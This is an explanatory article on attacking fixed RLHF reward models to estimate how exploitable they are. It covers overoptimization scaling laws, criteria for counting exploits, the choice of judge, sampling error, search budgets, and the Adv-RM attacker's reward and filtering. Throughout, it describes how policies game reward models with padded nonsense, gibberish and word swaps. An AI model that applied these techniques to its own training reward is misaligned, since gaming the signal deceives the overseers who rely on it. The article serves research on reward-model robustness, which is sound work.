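# Attacking fixed reward models to estimate how exploitable they are

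## Reward models and the reason for attacking them before training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reward model stands in for human raters, who are too slow and expensive to judge every answer in a training run.

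A reward model's imitation is imperfect, and a policy can exploit the flaws to raise its score. An exploit is a response that the reward model scores highly but that is bad according to a more trustworthy judgment, called the reference judgment. The reference judgment may come from people, a stronger model, or an answer that can be checked. Developers usually discover exploits during or after training, once the policy has begun to produce them. They can also look for exploits before training by holding the reward model's weights fixed, running a search against it, and counting how often the search finds a bad response with a high score.

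### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models learn from preference pairs. A labeler compares two responses to a prompt $x$ and marks one, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To build the reward model, the researchers copied the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a language model already trained on human demonstrations, and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights.

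The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first response:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset $D$ of pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

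Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the update would push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down about twice as strongly.

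The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing without a baseline. The loss also reflects only the kinds of response that labelers compared. A reward model can fit those well. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another. But accuracy on one distribution of responses doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the optimized policy produces a different distribution from the one the reward model learned on.

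### The objective of RLHF

RLHF starts from the SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and adjusts the policy $\pi_\phi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of training prompts. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved from the SFT model's. It is the average of $\log[\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its price. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the policy has come to write twenty times as often as the SFT model did loses $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$ from its score.

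*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. But the penalty does not depend on quality, so it penalizes a good answer and an exploit equally if training has made both more likely by the same factor.

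### Overoptimization

To show what happens when the penalty is too weak, the same group trained summarization policies against one reward model, with optimization ranging from light to heavy, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Overoptimization is this stage, when the score from the reward model under test (the proxy reward) still rises while true quality falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) says this commonly happens when optimizing a fixed learned reward model.

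Human labels are too expensive for tracing the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, as the ground truth instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

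They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ is the distance from the initial policy and $R$ the gold score, set to zero at the start, the results fit

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

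Here $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ how fast overoptimization reduces it (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient above). The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$ and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

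One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At still larger $n$ the gold score on this riddle recovered; the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

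Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL distance of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL distance, although they warned that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a comparable effect, so KL distance is not a suitable measure for comparing different optimization methods.

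Later work has returned to the effects of dataset size and policy size. Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as that of reward model size. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, and they report a close fit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Ignoring constants, the gain from their largest dataset, 300,000 comparisons, would stop growing at about 12.6 nats, and using a tenth as many comparisons would reduce the gain by only about a tenth. In the 2022 experiments, a policy of 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one of 1.2 billion, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) fairly objects that two sizes cannot rule out a threshold above which a more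 capable policy exploits the reward model much more.

These curves are of limited use before a training run, because producing them requires running the optimization, and they give an average score without showing which answers went wrong. Gao and colleagues also did not expect them to cover a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, because the models they studied were too weak to do so. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) complained that the only known way to measure a reward model's robustness was to run RLHF and see how long training took to go wrong, which required expensive human evaluation to detect. Attacking the reward model before training is an attempt to find the failures at lower cost and examine them one by one.

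### What freezing the weights achieves

A reward model with frozen weights always gives the same score to the same response to the same prompt. Researchers can therefore compare different attacks on equal terms, other laboratories can repeat them, and anyone who later retrains the reward model has a baseline for comparison. However, the results apply only to the version that was attacked.

Attacking a fixed reward model resembles ordinary RLHF, where the policy also mostly trains against a fixed target. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies about once a week, collecting new human comparisons between updates. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied such a cycle in simulation. In each of four rounds, they sampled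 answers from the latest policy, labeled them with a gold model, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it while keeping it fixed. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth.

Some reward models are not fixed. The system in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model, so that scoring adapts as the policy trains. An attack on a frozen copy would test the system only as it was when the copy was made.

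### How an attacker differs from an ordinary policy

Ordinary RLHF trains a policy to raise the reward model's score and gives it no instruction or incentive to write bad answers. An attacker is any procedure designed to find exploits, such as a specially trained policy, a program that swaps tokens or a guided decoder. The ordinary policy and the attacker can differ in their objective, starting point, distance limit and the texts they can produce. How much we can learn about ordinary training from an attack depends on how large each difference is.

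The most important difference between an attack and ordinary training is the objective. Ordinary training rewards high-scoring answers whether or not they are good, so many of the answers it finds are good. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as was best for it, it often still wrote decent answers with small quirks such as too much formatting. Their attacker, Adv-RM, is rewarded for answers that the target scores highly and a second reward model scores very low, which steers it away from decent answers. Other attackers are closer to ordinary training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one to raise the score while evading a detector of exploits, and they also describe the pressure of standard RLHF as milder.

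The starting point determines which exploits are easy to reach. An ordinary policy starts as the SFT model, and the ideal solution of its penalized objective only reweights what that model already writes. Some attackers also start there. Others start from a different model, or from a finished answer whose words a program replaces one at a time, and can produce text that no SFT model was likely to write.

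An attacker may also be freer to move away from the base policy. The RLHF objective penalizes KL divergence from that policy, whereas the reward of Adv-RM contains no KL term. Attackers can still have a KL penalty, and Beigi and colleagues keep one on theirs so that its language stays plausible. Not all ordinary runs have an explicit penalty either, and Gao and colleagues set theirs to zero in most experiments. Distance alone is also a poor measure of danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy case with three equally worthless outputs, of which the proxy rewards only the second, and a base policy that picks each a third of the time. A policy that always picks the first output has moved 1.1 nats without exploiting the proxy, while one that picks the second output half the time has moved only 0.06 nats and already collects undeserved reward.

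Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent, unlike the usual maker of adversarial examples, cannot choose its reward model's inputs freely and must produce them through its own actions. A chat policy acts by writing, so in principle it can produce any string of tokens. In practice it samples from a language model, which makes most strings extremely unlikely. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack that produces text that is not readable language at all, and contrasts it with Adv-RM, whose attacker generates natural language. The distinction is not sharp, because Adv-RM also found answers with stretches of nonsense in the middle.

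*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* proves that if every policy training could reach is also open to the attacker, then the largest possible gap between proxy and true reward is at least as large for the attacker as for training. But a real attack has to search this larger set of policies, and it may miss an exploit that ordinary training finds. A low exploit rate therefore doesn't guarantee that training will avoid exploits, nor does a high rate predict that training will find them.

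### From a proposal to a test

The idea of using an adversary to attack the reward goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They observed that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is typically static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. They proposed "adversarial reward functions", in which the reward would itself be an agent that looks for situations the system rated as high in reward but a human would label as low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. They also suggested adversarial training of learned rewards, but warned that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

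They only proposed it. Two years later, Leike and colleagues still called the gaming of reward models possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. According to Bukharin and colleagues, an adversarially trained verifier followed in 2024, but only for tasks whose answers a rule can check. In 2025 they attacked general reward models of up to 340 billion parameters, and they believe their work is the first to generate such attacks automatically without human knowledge of the domain. They used disagreement between two reward models, instead of people, to steer the search. This made the idea affordable, but the search misses errors that both models share.

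Someone running such a test today first defines what counts as success, including the baseline score and the judge, before looking at any output. They then attack the reward model within a stated budget of queries, edits or training steps. They assess the reachability of the exploits they find, meaning how likely ordinary training is to come across them and reinforce them. Next, they add the exploits to the preference data as rejected responses, retrain the reward model and attack it again. Finally, they run ordinary RLHF and check whether the policy develops the failures that the attack found.

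## Defining a successful exploit and reporting the rate

The exploit rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of prompts or responses on which a named attack, with a stated budget and judge, produces an exploit. Research groups differ on how high the score must be and how bad the answer must be to count as an exploit. They also use different judges and allow attackers different numbers of attempts, so published rates are seldom directly comparable.

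### Success criteria

Bukharin and colleagues used two tests for Adv-RM. The standard test compares the attack's response $y_1$ with another response $y_2$ to the same prompt, such as one that the SFT model wrote. The attack succeeds if the reward model and the reference judgment rank the two in opposite orders:

$$r_\theta(x,y_1) > r_\theta(x,y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

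In a simulation, $r_{\text{gold}}$ is the score of a gold reward model. In tests of real reward models, people or strong language models rank the pair instead.

A response can pass the standard test by luck. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of ordinary pairs correctly, and an experimenter draws two SFT answers at random and randomly labels one of them the attack. The reward model misranks 25% of such pairs, and half of those errors favor the labeled answer, so 12.5% of the attacks succeed even though neither answer was written to exploit the model. If the experimenter always labels the higher-scoring answer as the attack, the rate is 25%.

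Bukharin and colleagues noticed that similar responses could pass by chance in their simulation, and they added a strict test:

$$z_\theta(x,y_1) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad z_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < -1.96$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a score lies above or below the average for SFT answers. To pass the strict test, an attack must score above the average SFT answer on the proxy and have a gold $z$ below −1.96. The paper describes the second threshold as the bottom 5% of SFT answers, but in a normal distribution only 2.5% lie below −1.96. The strict test makes a large difference for weak attacks. TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms, passed the standard test on 18.8% of held-out prompts and the strict test on none, while Adv-RM passed both on every prompt. The strict test needs a numerical gold score. People or language models judged the attacks on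 real reward models, so the rates for those models come from the standard test alone.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, start from a benchmark pair with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. They edit the rejected answer into $\tilde y_l$ and count a success if

$$r_\theta(x,\tilde y_l) > r_\theta(x,y_w)$$

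This test needs no judge, so it is easy to run and repeat, but it assumes that editing a bad answer never makes it good. That assumption is safe when the edits scramble letters, but less so when they swap words fluently. If the rejected answer names the wrong city, a single swap may correct it, and the test would count the correction as an exploit. Tamber and colleagues discarded every prompt on which any of the models they were comparing already scored a rejected answer above the chosen one, and sampled 100 of the rest. All their successes are therefore due to the edits, but the rates leave out the prompts on which the models were weakest.

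*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* compares the attack with an answer by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, and counts a success if

$$r_\theta(x,y) > r_\theta(x,y_{\text{GPT-5}})$$

The paper doesn't judge the quality of the attack's responses, because its attacker, TOMPA, writes only gibberish. This rule would fail with a fluent attacker, since any answer that really was better than GPT-5's would count as an exploit. The threshold also varies by prompt. On one reward model, the GPT-5 answers averaged 17.5, but the answers to two prompts scored 28.8 and 30.6. The paper's controls show that the high success rate comes from the search. Random strings of tokens never beat the GPT-5 answers on that reward model, and one version of the attacker succeeded with 1.1% of its responses before training and with all of them afterwards.

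REFORM, the method of Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, has two conditions. The response must clearly belong to a known class, preferred or non-preferred, and the reward model must give it a score that contradicts the class. If $y'_+$ and $y'_-$ are new versions of a preferred answer $y_+$ and a non-preferred answer $y_-$, the score condition is

$$r_\theta(x,y'_+) < r_\theta(x,y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad r_\theta(x,y_+) < r_\theta(x,y'_-)$$

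The inequality on the right describes an exploit. It is the rule for edited answers plus a check that the answer is still bad. The inequality on the left describes a good answer that the reward model scores too low. This is also a fault, but it doesn't reward bad writing, so a rate that counts both overstates how exploitable the reward model is.

Pathmanathan and Huang measured their two conditions separately. Language models graded how well each new answer kept the harmfulness level of the original, and the paper also reports the share of answers that reversed the reward model's ranking. These figures don't determine how many answers meet both conditions. If 80% keep the harmfulness level and 60% reverse the ranking, the share that does both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

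Even an answer labeled "chosen" can still be bad. In one example, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, and both the chosen and the rejected answers offer suggestions, so an attack that outscores the chosen answer has only outscored a bad one.

### One response under every test

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg for a fully hard yolk. The chosen answer is "Ten to twelve minutes." An attacker edits the rejected answer until it reads "Eight minutes, as every trained chef knows," which has a proxy score of 1.4 from the reward model and a gold score of −1.5. SFT answers to the prompt have an average proxy score of 1.0 (standard deviation 0.5) and an average gold score of 0 (standard deviation 1). One SFT answer has a proxy score of 1.1 and a gold score of 0.2. The chosen answer has a proxy score of 1.3, and GPT-5's answer has a proxy score of 2.0.

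| Test | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM, standard | 1.4 > 1.1 and −1.5 < 0.2 | Success |
| Adv-RM, strict | Proxy z-score is 0.8, but gold z-score is only −1.5 | Failure |
| Edited answer against chosen | 1.4 > 1.3 | Success |
| GPT-5 reference | 1.4 < 2.0 | Failure |
| REFORM | 1.4 > 1.3, but evaluators disagree on whether an eight-minute yolk is hard | Failure |

Whether the attack succeeds under the standard test also depends on which SFT answer it is compared with. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, about 21% of SFT answers score above 1.4, and the attack would fail against any of them.

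The tests disagree here because the answer is only somewhat bad. A page of gibberish with a proxy score of 40 would pass all of them. Someone who wants to know how often the reward model favors clearly bad answers should ask the judge whether each answer is bad, as well as whether it is worse than another.

### The choice of judge

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three public reward models using several methods, including Adv-RM, and compared human judgments of the results with those of two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B. Four annotators rated about 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced them, and they could call two answers equally good. The language models rated pairs from 128 prompts. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times.

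| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

For the 70B model, the 12-point gap between people and DeepSeek-R1 is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. The 59-point gap between people and Llama 405B is more than nine standard errors. A reader who saw only the Llama figure would think the reward model was fairly robust.

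The kind of exploit may explain the pattern. Against the Skywork model, an answer that merely repeated the prompt could score well, which any competent judge would notice. The 340B model gave high scores to answers without punctuation, which is also easy to see. The 70B model gave high scores to long answers with nonsense somewhere in the middle, which a judge can overlook. Llama 405B also belongs to the same family as the 70B reward model and may make some of the same errors, but the experiment can't separate that effect from how hard the exploit is to notice.

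A judge that the attack fools will lower the measured rate, as Bukharin and colleagues point out. Let $q$ be the true share of attacks that succeed, $s$ the probability that the judge recognizes a true exploit, and $f$ the probability that it wrongly marks a harmless response as an exploit. The measured rate is

$$m = qs + (1-q)f$$

If the judge raises no false alarms, then $f = 0$ and $m = qs$, which cannot exceed $q$. If the human rate of 83% is correct, Llama 405B would have detected about 29% of the 70B model's exploits. A judge can miss exploits even when the attacker does not target it, because some answers selected to deceive one learned scorer will also deceive another model that learned from similar text.

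A judge model's false alarms raise the success rate it reports, so that rate is not always a lower limit on the true one. When TextFooler attacked the Skywork model, people found success in 20% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 56% and Llama 405B in 2%. If the people were right, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly marked at least 45% of the cases they judged unsuccessful as exploits.

Requiring a judge to pick the same answer in both orders can also reduce the rate. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first never gives a consistent verdict, so all its pairs count as failed attacks. The results should therefore include the number of undecided pairs.

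To check a judge model, people can label a random sample of the attack's responses, including some that the judge passed as harmless. Their labels give estimates of $s$ and $f$, which can be used to calculate the corrected rate, $q = (m-f)/(s-f)$. For example, if $s = 0.7$ and $f = 0.05$, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 54%. The sample has to come from the attack because a judge that recognizes ordinary bad answers may still miss those an attacker has selected.

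### Sampling error

In the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues give Adv-RM's success on 128 held-out prompts as 100% with a standard error of 0.00. The usual formula for the standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, always gives zero when every trial succeeds, even if there were only three trials. An exact confidence limit is more informative. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in $n$ independent trials would be $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

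$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 128 successes in 128 prompts, the lower limit is 97.7%. For 50 in 50, roughly the size of the human evaluation, it is 94.2%. For an attack that never succeeds, the same calculation gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, so after 0 successes in 128 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds on fewer than one prompt in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts with no successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives formulas for such rare failures and distinguishes the gaps in evidence that more data can close from those it can't. Testing more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't fix a judge that misses exploits or a search that is too weak to find them.

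These limits also apply only to the attacker the researchers ran. The standard errors that Bukharin and colleagues give for their simulation match those expected from sampling 128 prompts, so they don't show how much retraining the attacker with a different random seed would change the rate.

### Attempts and attack budgets

Many attacks make several attempts per prompt, and the success rate depends on how researchers count them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) applies this to jailbreaks, attempts to make a chat model comply with a harmful request. One published method counted a success if any of 392 attempts worked. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt then has a 98% chance of counting as a success, since $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$.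 The resulting rate is not directly comparable with that of a method that makes one attempt per prompt.

Attempts on the same prompt are often far from independent. In one of its attacks on a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* drew eight responses for each of 100 prompts. Of the 800 responses, 743 beat the GPT-5 answer, a rate of 92.9% per response. At least one response succeeded on 94 of the prompts, and all eight failed on the other six, which account for 48 of the 57 failures. The 800 responses therefore give much less information than one response to each of 800 prompts would. The standard error of the 92.9% is about 2.4 points, compared with 0.9 from the usual formula, which assumes independence.

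The success rate also depends on how an attacker chooses among its attempts. For each prompt, Adv-RM wrote four responses and submitted to the judge only the one with the largest weighted gap between the scores of two reward models. If the judge had checked all four and one success had been enough, the rate would have been the same or higher. For TextFooler, the paper's main text mentions 50 attempts per prompt and the appendix 100. Neither number is comparable with Adv-RM's four, because training Adv-RM's attacker had already taken about 190 GPU-hours, and a budget has to include training as well as attempts.

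Tamber and colleagues showed how a small search budget can make a model look robust. They tested a retriever, a model that scores documents for a search query, before and after training it to resist simple edits such as swapped letters and deleted words. They used two search sizes. The smaller search kept 8 candidate texts at a time, tried 8 variants of each, and stopped after 128 steps. The larger one used 16 candidates, 16 variants and 512 steps, which allows 16 times as many variants in total.

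| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| After training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The training seemed to remove seven-eighths of the successful attacks when tested with the smaller search, but it removed only about a fifth when tested with the larger one. The attacker did need more effort after the training, but a report based on the smaller search would have greatly overstated the protection. The experiment was on a retriever, so the exact numbers do not carry over to reward models, but the same problem can occur with any model that scores text, because a limited search can stop before it finds an exploit.

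A very large budget creates a different problem because almost every model fails. When Tamber and colleagues attacked reward models with word swaps proposed by a language model, the success rate was 99.3% before their defensive training and 97.0% after it. The average number of steps rose from 49 to 83, which shows the improvement much better. They recorded failed attacks as 512 steps, so the averages understate the effort the hardest cases would need. A curve of success against budget avoids both problems because it shows how quickly the attack succeeds and whether the rate is still rising when the search ends.

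### What a report must state

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded each attack result together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. They did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the judge or the budget was unclear. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. For an attack on a reward model, a reader needs the following:

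- the exact version of the reward model, and the template that combines prompt and response for scoring
- the success criterion as a formula, with its thresholds and the source of the comparison answers
- the judge and its instructions, the handling of ties and order, and its agreement with people on a sample of the attack's own responses
- the source and number of the prompts, any filtering, and whether the attacker trained on them
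- what the attacker could see (scores only, or also weights and gradients) and what kinds of text it could write
- the full budget, including training, queries and attempts per prompt, and the rule for choosing among attempts
- the number of successes and trials, whether a trial is a prompt or a response, and confidence limits that allow for several responses to one prompt
- the rate that ordinary SFT answers and an untrained attacker reach under the same criterion
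- success at several budgets, or the effort needed per success if nearly every attack works
- a random sample of the successful responses, so that readers can judge for themselves how bad they are

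## Training a policy to attack the reward model

A language model can learn to write exploits through the same kind of reinforcement learning that teaches chat models to write good answers, so a team that runs RLHF already has most of the code. Training takes many hours of compute, but the finished attacker can then write exploits for new prompts as quickly as any model writes answers.

An attacker rewarded only for high scores would be an ordinary RLHF policy, so the hard part is deciding what to reward. Adv-RM subtracts a second reward model's score from the first's. TOMPA scrambles the attacker's words, so the text that reaches the reward model isn't an answer. In Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), the attacker, called the Hacker, must produce responses that an exploit detector doesn't flag.

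### How Adv-RM rewards its attacker

Adv-RM uses the target reward model $r_1$ and a second reward model $r_2$, with each model's scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two separately trained reward models tend to give similar scores to text like their training data and different scores to other text. A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests that an answer is unlike the training data, and reward models make more errors on such answers.

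Bukharin and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation. Disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary SFT answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where the disagreement was much larger. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding extreme failures but a poor measure of the quality of ordinary answers.

An attacker that simply maximized disagreement could settle on answers that both models score highly, with the models differing only on how highly. To prevent this, Adv-RM multiplies the second model's score by a factor $\lambda$ of 8 to 12. It also sets a threshold $T(x)$, the average score that the target gives to SFT answers to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

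$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is a penalty for answers that the target scores no higher than an average SFT answer. According to the paper, it ensures that the lower line always gives a smaller reward than the upper one.

Here is an invented example with three responses to one prompt. Both models' scores for SFT answers to this prompt have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so $T(x) = 0$. The other settings are $\lambda = 10$ and $C = 25$. The last two columns show what the reward would be with equal weights on the two models, and what it would be with no threshold.

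| Response | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Reward | With $\lambda = 1$ | Without threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 3.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Answer with nonsense in the middle | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Openly bad answer | −1.2 | −2.6 | −26.2 | −26.2 | 24.8 |

The full rule gives the highest reward to the answer with nonsense in the middle, which is the only exploit of the three. With equal weights, the excellent answer gets the highest reward by a small margin because the target scores it so highly. Without the threshold, the openly bad answer gets the highest reward, even though it is useless to the attacker because the target already gives it a low score.

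The appendix of the Adv-RM paper gives the constant as $C = -25$, which has the wrong sign for the formula as printed. Subtracting −25 adds 25, so the openly bad answer would earn $-1.2 + 25 = 23.8$, more than the exploit. A reimplementation that used the printed formula and constant would therefore train the attacker to fall below the threshold. The number makes sense only as a penalty added to the score, giving $r_1 - 25$, which is the same as using $C = 25$ in the formula.

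Even with the correct sign, the lower line does not always give a smaller reward. If $\lambda r_2 > 25$, an answer that just clears the threshold gets a smaller reward than one that just misses it. For $\lambda = 10$, this happens when the second score is above 2.5. But an answer that scores 2.5 standard deviations above average on the second model is probably good, so this exception should do little harm to a search for bad answers.

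### Training the attacker and filtering its answers

The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and writes four responses to each prompt. The training algorithm, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), compares the reward of each response with the average reward of the others in its group. For $k$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, the advantage of response $i$ is

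$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the three responses in the table formed a group, their advantages would be 1.85, 34.1 and −35.95. Even the excellent answer would become slightly more likely, because the openly bad one lowers the average. Later, when the attacker rarely falls below the threshold, the excellent answer might appear beside two exploits like the one in the table. Its advantage would then be −21.5, and training would make it less likely. The attacker thus learns early on to avoid the large penalty by clearing the threshold, after which most of the remaining reward comes from lowering the second model's score.

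Adv-RM collects answers throughout the training run, not only from the finished attacker, and keeps those that meet two conditions:

$$r_1(x,y) > T(x) \quad\text{and}\quad z\big(r_1(x,y) - \lambda r_2(x,y)\big) > 1.96$$

The value $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the weighted difference exceeds its average for SFT answers. If the two models' scores for SFT answers have a correlation of 0.8 and $\lambda = 10$, the weighted difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 100 - 16} \approx 9.2$. The exploit in the table then has a $z$ of 2.2 and passes.

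With so much weight on the second model, the filter mostly checks whether $r_2$ is very low. In this example, an answer with a target score of 0.5 passes if its second score is below about −1.8. The filter uses no human or gold-model judgments, so the quality of the collection depends on the second model's accuracy. Some ordinary SFT answers will also pass, since about 2.5% of a normal distribution lies above 1.96.

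### What Adv-RM found

For the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and relabeled HelpSteer2-Preference, a public preference dataset, with the gold model's scores. They trained the target and the second model on these labels. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

The attacker clearly learned tricks that work on new prompts. On training prompts, 99.3% of the attacks passed the standard test, in which the target and the gold model rank a pair in opposite orders, and 92.9% passed the strict test, which requires a gold score far below the SFT average. On held-out prompts, 100% passed both. The difference between the strict-test pass rates on training and held-out prompts is too large to be sampling error alone, and the paper doesn't explain it.

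The alternatives did far worse. A policy trained with ordinary RLHF for 150 steps, instead of the optimal 50, passed the standard test on 7.6% of held-out prompts and the strict test on 1.3%. An attack that used a language model to rewrite answers in other styles, such as Shakespearean English and biblical prose, never succeeded.

The researchers also removed parts of Adv-RM one at a time.

| Version of Adv-RM | Strict success rate |
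|---|---|
| Complete | 92.9% |
| Without filtering | 73.3% |
| With equal weights for the two models | 16.4% |
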